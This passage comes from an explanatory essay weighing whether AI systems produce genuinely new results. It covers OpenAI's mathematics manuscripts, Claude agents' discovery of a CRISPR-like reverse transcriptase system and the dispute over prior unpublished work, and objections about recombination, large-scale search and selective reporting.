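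Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release in October. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026) presents 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't show whether the idea behind the proof was new. Calculating the model's success rate would also require the number of problems it tried and failed to solve.

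Headlines can also obscure failures. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* discusses a paper by an unreleased version of Claude on the distribution of prime numbers. The paper made a significant advance on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, but it brought nobody closer to proving the hypothesis.

### The enzyme dispute

Mathematicians can at least agree on whether a proof is correct and whether anyone has already published it. Novelty is much harder to recognise when the relevant earlier work is private, as it was for a biological result announced in September 2026.

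Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the discovery of array-associated reverse transcriptase (ART). Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. CRISPR, which scientists adapted for gene editing, is a bacterial defence system built around repeated stretches of DNA.

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a general instruction to look for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases in public databases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for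 earlier descriptions.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts of the session show Claude finding the pattern by reading the DNA directly. In laboratory experiments, they found that the virus copies the repeats into separate pieces of RNA during an infection. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and the results had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced them. The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein that goes with them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

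Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had just completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively and had put drafts of his dissertation, analyses and descriptions of these systems into his private account. He told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work (carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He thinks information about his research may have reached the model through training, but he considers it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

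Anthropic denies the first of these. In a statement reported in Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, the company says that it did not train Claude on users' input, that its molecular biology team has no access to such records, and that it knows of no published description of the system. Coincidence is also possible, and Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, notes that research groups often converge on the same result. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system.

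The transcripts are some evidence that the agent was not just repeating its training data. The repeats were in the DNA it was examining, so it did not need Mestre's notes to see them. But a transcript can't show why the agent found this pattern worth pursuing, and a model that had learned about such systems might notice one more quickly. To test this, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his work, or ask the original model about such systems without showing it any DNA. Outsiders can't run either test with confidence because they don't know what the training data contain.

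Even Anthropic describes the discovery as recognising a familiar kind of pattern in data that nobody had examined closely. Finkelstein calls this a needle-in-a-haystack search and stresses that leading experts organised it. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change, because the agents received only a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

### Recombination, search and selection

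Sceptics can reasonably reply that the models recombine what people have written and try far more possibilities than a person could, and that companies publish the successes. Gary Marcus, whose objections about unseen items came up earlier, says in Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* that a meaningful change in how people do science "is not really happening yet". The article describes AI systems as good at searching a space that scientists define, and for language models that space is an enormous amount of text.

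"Recombination" is a largely accurate description of the unit distance proof, and several of the mathematicians who checked the proof say much the same. But it does not support the strong reading, which limits networks to shallow, pairwise or verbatim regularities. To use class field towers on points in the plane, the model had to choose sizes for the primes, the radius and the number systems that made one exponential exceed another, and no earlier paper contained those choices for this problem. Saying that the model stayed inside the box comes close to the weak reading if the box includes everything derivable by combining all published mathematics, and the weak reading is true of most mathematicians as well.

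Large-scale search explains part of the success. An agent in Epoch's test can run its proof through Lean, read the errors and try again until the money runs out. On Gowers's measure, trial and error can easily replace a short sequence of hints. But the agent must still be able to carry out each trial. Gowers's experts can do without a ten-bit hint only because they can work through each of the thousand possibilities. The model needs a comparable skill, because it has to write the proofs that Lean checks.

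Selective reporting is the most damaging of the three objections if the question is how reliable models are. Wood points out that the unit distance result does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems and keeping what they solve. The choice of problems also favours AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have been on Erdős problems, and Litt says the effect on his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, had so far been minimal.

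None of this makes a correct proof less new. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results such as the unit distance proof an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics, and that would hold even if many failures went unreported. These results therefore refute the strong reading as a general statement about what networks can do, but they do not refute the weak reading.

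The cases are much weaker evidence that models can invent new methods. Bloom says the unit distance proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools, although he expects its ideas to have a major impact on discrete geometry. Gowers sees no obvious sign in the model's recorded reasoning that it explores possible hints less efficiently than people do. He expects AI to soon solve many problems that will be hard to dismiss as easier than they looked.
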